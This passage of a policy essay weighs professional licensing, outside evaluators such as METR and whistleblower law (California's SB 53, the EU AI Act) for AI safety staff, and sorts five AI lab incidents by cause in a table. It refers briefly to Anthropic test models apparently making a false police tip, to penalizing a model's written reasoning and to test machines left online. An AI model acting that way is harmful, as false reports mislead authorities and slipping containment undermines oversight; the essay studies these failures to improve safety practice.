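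Sharma argues that a licence shields engineers who refuse unsafe work, but a licence probably wouldn't have saved these three jobs. A hospital can dismiss a licensed doctor, though the doctor keeps the right to practise elsewhere. And the dispute at OpenAI was about sharing information, which professional rules treat much more cautiously than refusing an order.

The code of ethics of America's National Society of Professional Engineers shows how a duty to the public might apply. If an employer overrules an engineer in a way that endangers life or property, the engineer must notify the employer and any other appropriate authority. But the code also forbids engineers to reveal an employer's information without consent, unless the law or the code allows it. The OpenAI researchers would have had to show that there was a danger and that METR was an appropriate authority, and the public accounts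 don't establish whether either was true.

A disciplinary board would have been more useful, because it could have read the messages in confidence, questioned both sides and published a finding. Without that finding, a future employer has to decide whether to believe a company's statement or an open letter.

But a board could also have made the researchers' position worse. OpenAI might have reported them to the board, and a finding against them could have kept them out of the whole field rather than just one company. Most people qualified to sit on the board would have worked for OpenAI or one of its few competitors.

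Written permission would be a simpler protection. Anthropic signed an agreement with METR about Anthropic's own incidents. It lets employees share confidential information with the investigators, initially for eight weeks, so they don't have to guess what they may say. Such an agreement would have helped Balesni less, whose work involved other companies.

### What whistleblower law already covers

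Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has protected employees of frontier AI developers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer may not punish them for reporting what they have reasonable cause to believe is a breach of the act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. If an employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel.

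The protection depends on who receives the report. The act lists the state's Attorney General, federal authorities, the employee's superiors and certain colleagues with the authority to investigate or fix the problem. METR is none of these, so Korbak's conversations with METR would probably not qualify even if they had been about a catastrophic risk.

California could close this gap by adding approved outside evaluators to the list. It would then need to decide which evaluators to approve, and accreditation or a register with strict entry requirements would help. The credential that best protects a developer's staff might therefore be one held by the evaluators they talk to.

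An older California law protects employees who report a suspected violation of any law to a government agency or to someone in authority at the company. The EU's AI Act extends the bloc's whistleblower rules to reports of breaches of the act. But much of what worries safety staff is legal. Penalizing a model's written reasoning, for example, may be unwise without breaking any law.

A licence might help an employee who sues over a dismissal. In *Pierce v. Ortho Pharmaceutical Corp.* (1980), New Jersey's Supreme Court accepted that a professional code of ethics can sometimes support such a claim. Grace Pierce, a doctor, had resigned after opposing the development of a children's medicine that contained saccharin. Pierce still lost, because the court saw a difference of medical opinion and no clear breach of professional duty. A judge would also see many AI safety disputes as differences of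 professional opinion.

### Sorting the cases by cause

| Case | Did the knowledge exist? | Did the people involved lack it? | Could a qualified person have acted? | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's misplaced penalty | Yes | Probably not | Yes, by stopping the run | Organisational process |
| Anthropic's tests and the false police tip | Yes for checking and monitoring, no for curing the models' behaviour | Probably not | Yes, before the tests began | Organisational process, with some missing science |
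| The UK institute's setup error | Yes | Probably not | Yes, before the test began | Organisational process |
| Anthropic's statement about its speed-up | Only partly | Not about the uncertainty | Only with control over the public wording | Missing science and lack of independence |
| OpenAI's dismissals | Not a question of knowledge | No | Not while the employer could dismiss them | Lack of independence, if the researchers are right |

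A lack of individual skill isn't the most likely cause in any of the five cases, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because most of the facts come from the organisations that made the mistakes. Anthropic says it follows a "blameless postmortem culture", in which investigators look for faults in the system and avoid blaming individuals. This encourages staff to answer honestly, but it also means the published account probably wouldn't mention that an engineer lacked the necessary skill.

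Failures of skill are also less likely to become public. A break-in has a victim and leaves a log, but when an assessor misses a dangerous ability, the result is a reassuring report, and there may be many such reports. The OpenAI case is the least certain of the five because, by the company's account, it was a breach of policy and had nothing to do with independence.

Supporters of licensing can also object that the table separates skill from process too sharply, since professional habits are a kind of process. A well-trained electrician tests that a wire is dead even after a colleague has said the power is off. A test leader with the same habit would have checked that Anthropic's test machines were offline, even if someone had said they were. Under Britain's CHECK scheme, a named team leader is responsible for each test. A similar rule would have made one person responsible for a check that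 neither Anthropic nor Irregular made.

Surgery provides mixed evidence on this point. Haynes and colleagues (2009) introduced a safety checklist for surgical teams in eight hospitals around the world, and the death rate after surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8%. When Ontario's hospitals adopted checklists under a provincial policy, Urbach and colleagues (2014) found no significant fall in deaths. Perhaps the teams in the first study changed how they worked, while some in Ontario only filled in the form. Similarly, a licensed test leader who only signs a statement that the internet connection is closed may miss an open connection that they would have found if they had been required to try it.
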